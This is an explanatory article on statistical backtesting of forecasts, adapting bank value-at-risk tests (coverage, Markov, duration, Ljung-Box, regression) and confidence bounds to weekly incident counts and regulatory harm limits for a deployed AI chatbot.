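Berkowitz and colleagues use this version. The null hypothesis is that every b is zero and the intercept a gives the announced rate, so for the chatbot a = ln(0.0527/0.9473), or −2.89. A likelihood ratio test compares the fit with and without these restrictions. In either version, the analyst can also leave the intercept free and test only the other coefficients, to learn whether a rejection comes from a wrong average or from predictable exceedances.

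Like Kupiec's test, both versions rely on a large-sample approximation that fails when exceedances are rare. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026), for example, tested a 1% value-at-risk over 572 days using a model with 18 hidden market states. The dynamic quantile test rejected the model with a p-value of 0.017, while Christoffersen's own test, which looks back only one day, gave 0.137.

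The dynamic quantile test is often the more powerful of the two, but this p-value is probably too small. An accurate forecast would produce only five or six exceedances in 572 days. About one time in five, two of them would fall within four days of each other by chance, and a single such pair adds roughly 15 to the test statistic, whose cut-off is 12.59. The test would therefore reject an accurate forecast far more than 5% of the time.

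Berkowitz and colleagues use simulation instead of the approximation. The analyst generates thousands of artificial records in which the forecast is sound, computes the statistic for each, and counts how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one. A weekly incident record also needs simulation because it has only two or three exceedances a year.

### Which variables to test for a chatbot

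Lagged hits and the threshold are the standard predictors for banks. For a deployed AI system, variables that describe what the developer changed and who used the product are more promising.

| Variable | What the analyst can use on Friday | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version will serve next week, and how long ago it launched | An emergency rollback next Wednesday |
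| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Edits already made or scheduled | An unscheduled edit |
| Traffic mix | This week's share of, say, medical conversations | Next week's share |
| Sister products on the same model | Incidents that reviewers have already confirmed there | Reports still under review |
| Calendar | School terms and holidays | |

Clements and Taylor (2002) provide a precedent for the calendar row. According to Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, they used a logit with a variable for each part of a repeating cycle, which can detect exceedances that recur at a fixed interval. A chatbot popular with students might show such a pattern around exams.

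Analysts have to define these variables without hindsight. For a forecast made in April, they can use "weeks when version 3 was in service" but not "weeks when version 3 had the bug that engineers found in June", because nobody could have computed the second variable in April.

A significant coefficient also suggests how to fix the forecast. If exceedances follow system-prompt edits, the forecaster can raise the threshold or the announced rate after an edit. The developer may prefer to investigate how the edits affect the system.

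Candidate variables are easy to add, and each one tested raises the chance of a false finding. An analyst who tests ten unrelated variables separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the forecast is perfect. With few exceedances, some variable will nearly always seem to explain them. If there are three exceedances, a yes-or-no variable that is true in a random half of weeks has a 25% chance of having the same value in all three exceedance weeks. With ten such variables, the chance that at least one does so is 94%.

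Testing all the coefficients jointly controls the false-alarm rate if the p-value comes from simulation, but including variables that don't help predict exceedances makes real faults harder to detect. The chi-squared cut-off rises from 5.99 with two coefficients to 19.68 with eleven. Khalaf, Leccadito and Urga (2020), in *Multilevel and Tail Risk Management*, use formal multiple testing to combine evidence about the frequency, timing and size of exceedances. For the chatbot, an analyst would do better to name two or three variables before the year starts. Any others found in a wider search can be tested on the next year's data, rather than on the data used to find them.

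### Whose information?

The forecaster may not have had all of these variables. For example, the team that forecasts chatbot incidents might not have access to the incident log for the company's coding assistant. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage*, formalize this by having the tester compute a threshold's coverage given a larger information set than the forecaster used to set it. When they compare forecasts of severe falls in economic growth, the larger set contains the variables from all the competing models.

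A forecast can be sound given the smaller set and faulty given the larger one, as in the coin example if nobody told the forecaster about the coin. A rejection then means that somebody in the company could have made a better forecast. It doesn't settle whether to blame the forecaster or the company's habit of not sharing its logs, but that may not matter much to an auditor concerned with users' safety.

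Testing a forecast only against the forecaster's own information can favor forecasts that use little information. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared three forecasts of the 1% value-at-risk for S&P 500 futures between 2008 and 2022. The crudest took the 1% point of the previous 250 days' returns. When they tested whether each forecast was correct given its own value, only the crude forecast passed, with a p-value of 0.321 against 0.003 and 0.006 for the other two. But it had the worst average accuracy score (lower is better), at 5.11 against 4.02 and 4.09. Its threshold reacts slowly when a crisis begins. A threshold that hardly moves contains little information, so a test that conditions on it is not much stricter than a test of average frequency.

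The same could happen with incidents. If a forecaster announces a threshold of 4 every week, whatever the developer launches, the threshold cannot help predict exceedances in the regression because it never varies. The analyst has to add the variables that the forecaster ignored.

### Incidents confirmed late

Many of the facts in a finished incident record weren't available when the forecaster needed them. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the gap between a decision and the news of its outcome the "blind period". Card companies learn of a fraudulent payment days or weeks later, when the customer complains, and medical outcomes can take months or years. Chatbot incidents have a similar delay because reviewers need time to confirm each one.

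An analyst who forgets this delay will reject good forecasts. Suppose again that the chatbot's mean is either one or three incidents a week, but that it now depends on a hidden fault. Each fortnight, there is an even chance that the fault is present for both weeks, which raises the mean to three. Reviewers need four weeks to confirm incidents, and until then nobody can tell real ones from false reports. With a threshold of 4, the best exceedance rate anyone could announce is therefore 9.4% every week.

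A year later, the analyst has the final counts. The chance of an exceedance in the second week of a fortnight was 2.5% when the first week had no incidents and 17.9% when it had five. If the record is long enough, a regression on the previous week's final count will detect this relationship and reject the forecast, even though nobody could have improved it with what was known at the time.

The lagged hits cause the same error, because last week's exceedance indicator is unknown until reviewers finish. In this example, an exceedance in the first week of a fortnight raises the chance of one in the second from 9.4% to 18.1%. Holzmann and Eulert give the general rule that, for a forecast made h periods ahead, conditional coverage guarantees independence only between exceedances at least h periods apart. When review takes four weeks, the latest complete count at the end of week t is for week t−4,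 so the forecast for week t+1 is in effect made five weeks ahead. The most recent hit in the regression should therefore be from five weeks before the target. Exceedances less than five weeks apart may cluster even when the forecast is correct given what was known, but the clustering is still real and may matter a good deal to the people harmed.

Late confirmation can also change whether a week counts as an exceedance. Suppose the forecaster predicts incidents confirmed within four weeks, with a mean of 2, but a fifth of all incidents take longer to confirm. The final mean is then 2.5, and the final count exceeds the threshold of 4 in 10.9% of weeks instead of 5.27%. The forecaster and the analyst need to agree in advance on a closing date for each week's count.

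A forecaster should still use early signs, even though late confirmations are excluded. If unconfirmed reports double in a week and the forecaster doesn't change the announced rate, an analyst can fairly test whether the number of reports predicted the exceedances. Some faults leave no early signs, though. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days with about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring the transactions always detected a change in the kind of transaction, but it never detected a change in which ones were fraudulent when the transactions looked the same as before. Similarly, if a chatbot starts giving worse answers to the same questions, the decline could go unnoticed unless someone examines the answers.

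To run any of these tests fairly, the analyst needs to know what the records looked like each Friday. Most incident databases overwrite a report's status when reviewers confirm it, which destroys that information. The developer should save a dated copy of the database every week, before the forecaster announces the next threshold.

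## An accurate forecast and a respected safety limit are different claims

Every test so far judges the forecast by comparing incidents with thresholds that the forecaster chose. Suppose a regulator sets a safety limit of three incidents per million conversations, which for the chatbot means an average of three a week. No coverage test can show whether the chatbot meets this limit, because the calculation doesn't use it.

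### Four combinations

| Forecast | Limit | True weekly mean | Mean the forecaster expects | Threshold | Announced exceedance rate | Actual exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Kept | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Accurate | Broken | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Inaccurate | Kept | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Inaccurate | Broken | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5.3% | 37.1% |

The first row shows the same chatbot as before. In the second, a new model version has doubled the number of incidents, and the forecast has been updated to match. The threshold rises to 7 and is exceeded as often as predicted, so the forecast will usually pass a backtest even though the chatbot causes a third more incidents than the regulator allows.

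In the third row, the forecaster overestimates the effect of a safety fix and expects one incident a week when there are still two. The forecast would have about seven exceedances in a year instead of one, so a backtest would probably reject it, even though the chatbot is well within its limit. In the last row, the forecaster has missed the new model version. An analyst who knows only that these two forecasts failed can't tell which chatbot is over the limit.

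Bank supervisors address the case in the second row by requiring more capital from a bank that announces a higher value-at-risk. A chatbot forecaster faces no such penalty for raising its threshold from 4 to 7. The regulator should therefore ask for the expected mean as well as the threshold, because a forecaster who accurately announces a mean of 4 has reported a breach of the safety limit.

### A harm rate that rises every exam season

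Suppose students use the chatbot differently during 13 weeks of exams, and the harm rate rises from 1.5 to 3.5 per million conversations while traffic stays the same. The average over the year is still 2. The forecaster knows the calendar and announces a threshold of 3 in ordinary weeks and 6 in exam weeks. The chance of an exceedance is 6.6% in an ordinary week and 6.5% in an exam week, so knowing whether it is exam season barely helps to predict an exceedance.

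Suppose the regulator also sets a fixed limit of four incidents in any week. The count exceeds it in 1.9% of ordinary weeks and 27.5% of exam weeks, so exam weeks, which make up a quarter of the year, account for about five-sixths of the breaches. The chance of a breach is 22% after a week with one and 7% after a week without one. With a long enough record, a test would reject the hypothesis that breaches are independent, but that would not be evidence against the forecast.

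Campbell treats clustered violations as a sign that a bank's value-at-risk responds too slowly to changing markets. That reading makes sense for a forecast threshold, which is supposed to move with the risk. Breaches of a limit that is meant to stay fixed will cluster whenever the harm rate is high, so the independence requirement applies only to forecast thresholds. These clusters still matter to the developer because they show when to put more reviewers on duty.

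The chatbot meets the first limit, three per million, if the limit applies to the year's average, but exam season puts it over if the limit applies to each week. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009), a manual on comparing groundwater with fixed standards, distinguishes limits on an average from limits on high readings. Many drinking-water limits assume decades of exposure at the average concentration. Nitrate, however, can deprive an infant of oxygen after a short exposure, so the EPA allows only a small share of individual readings to exceed its limit. A chatbot regulator would need to choose between limiting the average and limiting high readings before anyone could test compliance.

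### A forecast that follows the harm upwards

In the second case, the mean weekly harm count doubles from 2 to 4 over a year, growing by about 1.3% a week. The forecaster re-estimates the mean every Friday from the previous 13 weeks. Those counts are on average seven weeks older than the week being forecast, so the estimate is about a tenth too low.

When the true mean is 2.2, the forecaster expects 2.0 and announces a threshold of 4 at 5.3%. The actual exceedance rate is 7.2%. Near the end of the year, when the true mean is 4 and the forecaster expects 3.6, a threshold of 7 comes with a promised rate of 3.2% and an actual rate of 5.1%. (These figures ignore the random error in each estimate, which would add some exceedances.)

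A year of data is rarely enough to detect a gap this small. If exceedances occur in 7.2% of weeks, the exact test, which rejects at seven or more exceedances, has an 8% chance of rejecting the forecast. An analyst would need about 17 years of weekly records for an 80% chance of distinguishing 7.2% from 5.3%.

The mean rises above the limit of three in week 31 and stays there for the last five months. The backtest still passes because the forecaster is nearly right every week. To see the rise, an analyst has to compare the counts with a fixed benchmark, such as the limit.

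Aviation has thresholds that move this way. *Alert levels calculation*, guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, calculates each year's alert levels from the preceding period's rates, at one, two and three standard deviations above their average. In its example, yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the alert levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. If the rate climbed by the same amount every year, both the average and the standard deviation would be higher. With a four-year window, each new rate would be 2.24 standard deviations above the average, however steep the climb, so it would pass the second level every year but never reach the third.

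### Why failing to find a breach proves little

The regulator can leave out the forecast and test the counts directly against the limit. The usual null hypothesis would be that the harm rate is within the limit, at most three per million. With two weeks of data, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% rejects this at 11 or more incidents. A chatbot that averages four incidents a week is over the limit, but it would have fewer than 11 in 82% of two-week periods and so would usually pass. With so little data, a pass is weak evidence that the harm rate is within the limit.

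The same problem affects tests before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result on 520 prompts should shift an evaluator's beliefs, and the shift is smaller for rarer harms. If the evaluator is deciding whether a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, which is strong evidence against it. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

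The alternative is to ask the developer for evidence that the true rate is below the limit, which requires more than an observed rate below it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists confidence bounds on harm rates among its methods, yet in its example an organisation accepts a system because the estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate from 9 failures in 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be 0.29, which is above the threshold. With 180 failures in 1,000 trials, a true rate much above 0.20 would be implausible.

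### The Clopper–Pearson bound

An *upper confidence bound* turns this into a rule. Let x be the number of incidents in n conversations. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the harm rate p_U at which a record this good or better would have a probability of exactly 5%:

P(X ≤ x | n, p_U) = Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n,k) × p_U^k × (1 − p_U)^(n−k) = 0.05

Here X is the random number of incidents and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. At any rate above p_U, x or fewer incidents would be even less likely, so the analyst rules those rates out. If conversations are independent and the harm rate is constant, the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The matching lower bound is the rate at which x *or more* incidents would have a probability of 5%.

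Suppose the chatbot has 16 incidents in eight weeks, or two per million conversations. At a rate of exactly three per million, the expected number would be 24, and the chance of 16 or fewer would be 5.6%. That is above the 5% cutoff, so a rate of three per million can't be ruled out. Raising the rate until the chance drops to 5% gives an upper bound of 3.04 per million, so the developer narrowly fails to show that the chatbot is within the limit. If a ninth week brings two more incidents, the bound falls to 2.97 and the developer succeeds.

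With no incidents, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). One incident-free week of a million conversations gives a bound of 2.996 per million, just below the limit. But a chatbot that averages four incidents a week has a 62% chance of at least one incident-free week in a year. The regulator therefore has to fix the test period in advance, or the developer could submit the best week.

The bound also assumes a constant harm rate. It applies to the average over the period, which is lower than the current rate when the rate is rising. In the example of the doubling rate, the first 30 weeks would produce about 74 incidents, giving an upper bound of 2.99 a week. The developer could announce that the chatbot was within its limit of three just as the rate was about to pass it. EPA warns that the mean is not stationary when there is a trend, and recommends a confidence band around the trend line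 instead.

### Supported, refuted or unresolved

A test with two verdicts has to count an uncertain result as either a pass or a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate, adds a third verdict. A claim about a rate is *supported* only if the rate's upper confidence bound is at or below a threshold fixed before the test. It is *refuted* if admissible evidence shows a violation, and *unresolved* if the evidence is inadequate. (A fourth status covers claims that don't apply to the system.) The framework forbids full deployment while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

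Srivastava's invented example is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers force it to attempt 25 refunds above its authorised limit, and none goes through. The upper bound on their success rate is 13.7%, above the 10% threshold, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds is unresolved. The developer then adds an independent check on the server, and a separate reviewer runs 60 attempts. None succeeds, which lowers the bound to 6.0% and supports the claim for that version under those conditions. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets, because there is no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never happen.

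These bounds come from two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side. Elsewhere, Srivastava uses one-sided bounds and calculates that 29 clean trials are enough for a 10% threshold, whereas a two-sided interval requires 36. A developer with 30 clean trials would pass with the one-sided bound but fail with the two-sided one, so the regulator should specify the type of bound as well as the threshold. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions.

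Its definition of "refuted" does not name a bound for rates. A natural choice is the rule in EPA's groundwater guidance, under which a well complies if the whole confidence interval lies below the standard and is in violation if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval straddles the standard, the correct decision is uncertain. For the chatbot over 26 weeks, with one-sided 95% bounds and a limit of three per million, 63 or fewer incidents would support the claim, 94 or more would refute it, and any number in between would leave it unresolved.

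| True harm rate, per million | Supported | Unresolved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 6% | below 0.1% |
| 2.7 | 21% | 78% | 0.4% |
| 3.3 | 0.6% | 79% | 20% |
| 4 | below 0.1% | 15% | 85% |

Half a year is enough to classify most chatbots whose harm rates are far from the limit. The usual verdict for those within 10% of the limit, above or below, is "unresolved".

### Who has to prove what

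A regulator that lets the chatbot carry on as before when the result is "unresolved" is in effect presuming that it complies, while one that makes the developer restrict it is presuming a breach. EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026), part of a manual on surveying sites for leftover radioactive material, allows either presumption but has planners first work out which mistake would be worse near the limit.

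The argument for presuming compliance is that intervention is expensive and may be unnecessary. EPA wants positive evidence that groundwater exceeds a standard before it requires a clean-up, because clean-ups are costly and difficult. Withdrawing a chatbot would also affect many users it had never harmed. The drawback is that missing data benefits the developer, because a breach is harder to prove with fewer weeks of records or fewer reviewed reports.

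EPA recommends reducing this problem by choosing the power first and accepting whatever false-alarm rate results. With 13 weeks of data and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chatbot's regulator would detect a true rate of four per million only 57% of the time. To detect it at least 80% of the time, the regulator would have to declare a violation at 46 incidents instead of 51, and would wrongly flag a chatbot exactly at the limit about 15% of the time.

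Presuming a breach puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the logs and can collect more data. It also limits the chance of clearing a chatbot that is over the limit. But many compliant systems will fail the test. In the table, a chatbot at 2.7 per million is within the limit but fails 79% of the time. EPA warns that a high percentage of sites slightly below their limit will fail unless surveyors take many measurements.

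It is reasonable to require more soil measurements, because taking a sample harms nobody. But evidence about a deployed chatbot comes from conversations that may harm people, and the successful nine-week record above includes 18 incidents. A new chatbot has no record, so under this presumption it could launch only as a restricted pilot or based on tests that predict its behaviour in use.

The size of a breach matters too. EPA notes that radiation protection models treat health risk as proportional to dose, so a dose 10% over the limit carries only 10% more risk than a dose at the limit. Planners may therefore tolerate more mistakes right at the limit if the survey reliably catches large breaches. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose incidents are all about equally serious. At 3.3 incidents per million, it causes 10% more harm than the limit allows, and failing to detect that excess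 is much less serious than failing to detect a rate of six per million.

A regulator can also change the presumption as evidence arrives. Under EPA's groundwater rules, a site is presumed to comply until monitoring confirms that a pollutant exceeds its standard. The operator then has to prove that the clean-up worked. If the same approach were applied to the chatbot, 94 incidents in half a year would trigger restrictions, and the developer would then need a half-year at the same traffic with 63 or fewer to lift them. For incidents that could kill, a regulator might reasonably presume a breach from the start, as some programmes that screen contaminated sites already do.

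## Tests for clustering of exceedances

A yearly total doesn't show whether the exceedances were clustered. Three in 52 weeks is about what the chatbot's forecaster predicted, but three in a row would suggest that a fault lasted three weeks and the forecast didn't adjust. Malecka (2021) points out in *Testing for a serial correlation* that clustering may matter more to a bank in practice than the average rate, because a series of large losses can bankrupt it.

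### The Markov test

Christoffersen's 1998 Markov test compares how often exceedances occur after a week with an exceedance and after a week without one. It is named after the first-order Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for next week depend only on what happened this week.

The analyst sorts the year's 51 pairs of successive weeks into a two-by-two table. If the chatbot has three exceedances in consecutive weeks somewhere in the middle of the year, the table is:

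| | Next week quiet | Next week an exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| This week quiet | 47 | 1 |
| This week an exceedance | 1 | 2 |

Let π01 be the probability of an exceedance after a quiet week and π11 the probability after an exceedance. Write n01 for the number of times an exceedance followed a quiet week, and so on for the other cells. The likelihood of the record is

L(π01, π11) = (1 − π01)^n00 × π01^n01 × (1 − π11)^n10 × π11^n11

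The best estimates are the observed shares, 1/48 for π01 and 2/3 for π11. If exceedances are independent, the two probabilities are equal, and the best single estimate is 3/51. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LR = 2 × [ln L(1/48, 2/3) − ln L(3/51, 3/51)] = 2 × (−6.77 + 11.41) = 9.28

The usual cut-off is 3.84, as for Kupiec's ratio, so the test rejects independence easily.

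Now suppose the three exceedances are months apart. None comes in the week right after another, so the estimates are 3/48 and 0, and the ratio is only 0.38, which is appropriately low for scattered exceedances. But exceedances in weeks 25, 27 and 29 produce the same table and the same ratio. The Markov test misses this cluster of three bad weeks out of five because no two of them are adjacent.

Even when exceedances do depend on the previous period, the Markov test often fails to detect it. Campbell gives an example with a 5% value-at-risk in which an exceedance follows 20% of exceedances but only 4.2% of other days. The average rate is correct, but an exceedance is nearly five times as likely the day after another one. With a year of daily data, the test detects this clustering 56% of the time.

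The Markov test would be much less effective on a chatbot's weekly record. With the same two probabilities, only about a third of 52-week years would contain a pair of adjacent exceedances, compared with 12% if exceedances were independent. In the other two-thirds, the test could not detect clustering.

### Testing coverage and independence together

Christoffersen also proposed a joint test of conditional coverage, whose null hypothesis is that both probabilities equal the announced rate p. Its ratio is the sum of the independence ratio and Kupiec's ratio for the same 51 weeks, and the cut-off rises to 5.99 because the test has two degrees of freedom. For the chatbot, Kupiec's ratio is only 0.04 because three exceedances in 51 weeks is close to the announced 5.27%. The joint ratio is 9.32 when the exceedances fall in consecutive weeks, which is still a rejection, and 0.41 for the other two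 patterns.

A joint test can detect either fault, but its higher cut-off makes it less likely to detect a fault that occurs alone. In Campbell's example, it detects the clustering 50% of the time, compared with 56% for the independence test. Similarly, if the chatbot's only two exceedances of the year fell in adjacent weeks, the independence ratio of 4.34 would be high enough to reject, but the joint ratio of 4.54 would not. An analyst who has already run a coverage test and wants to check for clustering should use the independence test by itself.

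The number of exceedances matters more than this choice. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* reports the joint test's power over 572 days at two coverage rates, with the same strength of dependence. At a 5% rate, with about 29 expected exceedances, the probability of an exceedance was 24% after an exceedance and 4% otherwise, and the test detected the dependence 84% of the time. At a 1% rate, with about six expected, the probabilities were 20.8% and 0.8%, and the test detected the dependence only 43% of the time. The test reached 80% power at the 1% rate only when an exceedance had roughly an even chance of being followed by another.

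The chatbot's forecaster could get more exceedances to test by announcing a second, lower threshold. With a mean of two incidents a week, the count exceeds 2 in 32% of weeks, which gives about 17 exceedances a year instead of 2.7. Berkowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that banks report value-at-risk at 1%, 2.5% and 5% together. A cluster of weeks with three or four incidents is less alarming than a cluster of weeks with five or more, but the analyst is much more likely to find it.

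### Gaps between exceedances

Peter Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier proposed a different approach in 2004, based on the number of periods from one exceedance to the next. If every week has the same probability p, the probability that the next exceedance comes exactly d weeks after the last one is

P(D = d) = (1 − p)^(d−1) × p

The *hazard* is the probability of an exceedance in a given week, given how long it has been since the last one. If exceedances are independent, the hazard is p however long the wait has been. When exceedances cluster, the hazard is high just after an exceedance and then falls, which produces many short gaps and a few very long ones.

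To test for this, the analyst fits a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts. Its hazard is

h(D) = a^b × b × D^(b−1)

The shape parameter b determines whether the hazard changes over time. When b = 1, the hazard is constant and equal to a. When b is below 1, the hazard falls with time, which indicates clustering. It rises when b is above 1, which indicates that exceedances are spaced more evenly than chance would produce. An independence test compares the best fit with b free to the best fit with b = 1. A conditional coverage test also sets a = p in the restricted fit.

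The waits before the year's first exceedance and after its last are incomplete, because the record doesn't show when the first wait began or when the last one ended. The analyst therefore uses only the fact that each wait lasted at least as long as the part observed. No formula gives the best values of a and b, so a computer has to search for them.

For exceedances in weeks 25, 27 and 29, the best-fitting shape is about 0.5, so this test detects the cluster that the Markov test missed. But the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and it rises only to 3.2 for exceedances in weeks 25, 26 and 27. Three exceedances give only two complete gaps, and two short gaps are weak evidence about the shape.

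With more data, the duration test can detect faulty value-at-risk measures more often than the Markov test. Campbell reports that in one of Christoffersen and Pelletier's settings, the duration test did so 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the Markov test.

### Several lags at once

The Ljung–Box test extends the comparison of adjacent weeks to longer intervals. For each lag k, the analyst calculates the autocorrelation r(k), the correlation between the exceedance indicator and its own value k weeks earlier. The statistic combines the first m of them:

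LB(m) = n(n + 2) × [r(1)²/(n−1) + r(2)²/(n−2) + … + r(m)²/(n−m)]

If exceedances are independent and n is large, LB(m) follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, so with five lags the cut-off is 11.07.

| Three exceedances in 52 weeks | Markov ratio (cut-off 3.84) | Ljung–Box, five lags (cut-off 11.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive weeks | 9.3 | 28.4 |
| Alternate weeks | 0.4 | 28.9 |
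| Months apart | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The alternate weeks give an autocorrelation of 0.64 at lag two and 0.29 at lag four, and the five-lag test picks up both.

Spectral tests don't require choosing a number of lags. They break the record into cycles ranging in length from two weeks to the whole year. In an independent sequence, all cycles have the same expected strength, so the running total of their strengths, from the slowest cycle to the fastest, is roughly a straight line. The Cramér–von Mises version sums the squared departures from that line, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version uses the largest departure. With enough data, these tests can detect correlation at any lag, but three exceedances a year provide very little information.

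### Why small samples need simulated p-values

The chi-squared cut-offs assume a large sample, and the number of exceedances matters more than the number of weeks. Suppose the chatbot has two exceedances in a year, within five weeks of each other. The five-lag Ljung–Box statistic is then about 13, which exceeds the cut-off and corresponds to a p-value of about 2%. But two exceedances placed at random in 52 weeks fall that close together 18% of the time, so an analyst who relied on the chi-squared table would wrongly find clustering in nearly one in five such years.

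The Markov test errs in the other direction: it rejects too rarely. With three exceedances, its ratio can be about 0.4, 2.4 or 9.3, with almost nothing in between, so it passes the 3.84 cut-off only when all three are consecutive or in a couple of odd cases at the ends of the year. This happens by chance 0.2% of the time. Averaged over all the numbers of exceedances that an accurate forecast might produce, the false-alarm rate is about 1.3% instead of 5%. The same strictness makes the test less likely to detect real clusters.

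Berkowitz and colleagues measured these errors in samples of 250 to 1,500 days. With chi-squared cut-offs for a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, and a 1% value-at-risk over 250 days, the Markov test rejected 5% of accurate forecasts. The geometric test, a discrete version of the duration test, rejected 53%. More data didn't always help. At the 5% level, the Markov test's false-alarm rate rose from 13% with 250 days to 21% with 1,000.

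They therefore simulate the p-values, using a method by the econometrician Jean-Marie Dufour. With N simulated records of an accurate forecast,

p-value = (1 + number of simulated statistics larger than the real one) / (N + 1)

The method breaks ties between equal statistics with random numbers, and it has the correct false-alarm rate for any sample size.

To test independence alone, the analyst can hold the number of exceedances fixed and shuffle their positions. With three exceedances in 52 weeks, a computer can check all 22,100 possible placements without drawing random samples. With this method, the alternate-week pattern has a Ljung–Box p-value below 0.5%, which confirms that the evidence of clustering is not a product of the wrong cut-off.

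The p-value from a clustering test is uninformative when a year has fewer than two exceedances, which happens in 23% of years if the forecast for the chatbot is accurate.

### Four trading desks

Berkowitz and colleagues compared these tests using data from four trading desks at a large international bank. They had daily profits and losses and the bank's own 1% value-at-risk for each desk, covering 623 to 873 days per desk and 2,930 in total. They scaled the figures to protect the bank's anonymity and didn't know exactly what each desk traded. The desks had different staff and little overlap in their assets.

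The bank used *historical simulation*, which sets the threshold at the level exceeded on the worst 1% of recent days. It gives the oldest of those days as much weight as the newest, so it reacts slowly when markets become volatile, like the crude S&P 500 forecast described earlier, and exceedances cluster.

To find out which tests would detect faulty forecasts, the researchers fitted a model of changing volatility to each desk's results, simulated 10,000 trading histories from it, and forecast each one by historical simulation with a 250-day window. This made every forecast faulty in a known and realistic way. They set the false-alarm rate at 10% and used simulated p-values. The table shows how often four of the eight tests detected the fault at the 1% level with 250 and 1,500 days of data.

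| Desk | Markov | Ljung–Box, five lags | Geometric duration | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% → 20% | 32% → 60% | 33% → 41% | 42% → 74% |
| 2 | 21% → 16% | 23% → 42% | 37% → 51% | 45% → 62% |
| 3 | 7% → 3% | 12% → 13% | 14% → 4% | 33% → 69% |
| 4 | 23% → 20% | 26% → 51% | 41% → 60% | 47% → 66% |

The regression test is a logit version of Engle and Manganelli's test, which predicts each exceedance from the previous day's exceedance and threshold. It was the best test at the 1% level for every desk and sample size. At the 5% level it was usually the best in small samples, but the geometric test did better on two desks with more data. On the fourth desk with 1,500 days, the geometric test reached 94%, compared with 84% for the regression test.

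The Markov test gained almost nothing from six times as much data because it checks only whether an exceedance makes another more likely the next day. Volatility in these simulations rises and falls over weeks, so an exceedance makes another more likely at some point in the following weeks, but not very likely the next day. With 250 days, the Weibull duration test had less power than the Markov test on three of the four desks, so the advantage Christoffersen and Pelletier found for it (46% against 28%) doesn't hold in general. The geometric version was usually much better, probably because it treats gaps between exceedances as whole numbers of days.

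On the third desk, every test except the regression had little power, and with 1,500 days of data the Markov test rejected faulty forecasts less often than it would have rejected accurate ones. Unusually, this desk's gains raised volatility more than its losses did. A large loss was therefore a poor predictor of further losses, and tests that used only past exceedances had little useful information. The regression was the only test that used the information in the threshold.

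These power figures are somewhat too high because the researchers left out simulated histories for which they couldn't compute a test. With 250 days and a 1% value-at-risk, an accurate forecast has no exceedances in 8% of samples. The Weibull test needs more than one exceedance, and they could compute it for only about 70% of samples. If uncomputable samples count as passes, the regression test's power on the first desk falls from 42% to 38%.

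The researchers then tested the bank's real forecasts.

| Desk | Exceedances | Expected | Tests that rejected at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | None |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Only a regression using all four desks' thresholds |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | Markov, regression and both spectral tests |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Ljung–Box with five lags, geometric duration |

Volatility clearly changed over time on all four desks, and historical simulation ignores such changes, so one would expect more rejections than the tests produced. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that the samples were too short, that chance played a part, or that the bank had adjusted its method in ways that made it harder to reject.

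Not all the rejections are evidence of clustering. The third desk had one exceedance when six were expected. A single exceedance can't cluster, so the desk must have failed because it had too few. All the tests except the Ljung–Box and spectral tests check coverage as well as independence, and a wrong frequency can affect even those two types through their simulated p-values. On the fourth desk, the Ljung–Box statistic was 0.03 with one lag and 38.6 with five. A single pair of exceedances two to five days apart would produce about the larger value, so the p-value of 0.009 probably depends on the timing of two days out of 623.

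The second desk's result is more encouraging for a developer with several products. No test that used only that desk's record rejected its forecasts, but adding the other desks' thresholds to the regression gave a p-value of 0.04. A chatbot developer could similarly add forecasts for sister products built on the same model. The desk's result was one rejection among many tests, though, so it needs confirmation on new data.

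### Looking back further than one period

The Markov test's worst weakness is that it checks only the previous day for an exceedance. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: A Generalized Markov Framework*, removes this weakness by checking whether any of the previous k days had one. The test still uses a two-by-two table and the same formula.

For the chatbot with exceedances in weeks 25, 27 and 29 and k = 5, nine weeks fall within five weeks after an exceedance, and two of them have exceedances. Of the 38 other weeks that count, only one does. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 3.5, compared with 0.4 for the original test. The 3.5 is slightly below the chi-squared cut-off, but only about 2% of the possible placements of three exceedances give a statistic at least that high, so the test rejects independence when the p-value is based on those placements.

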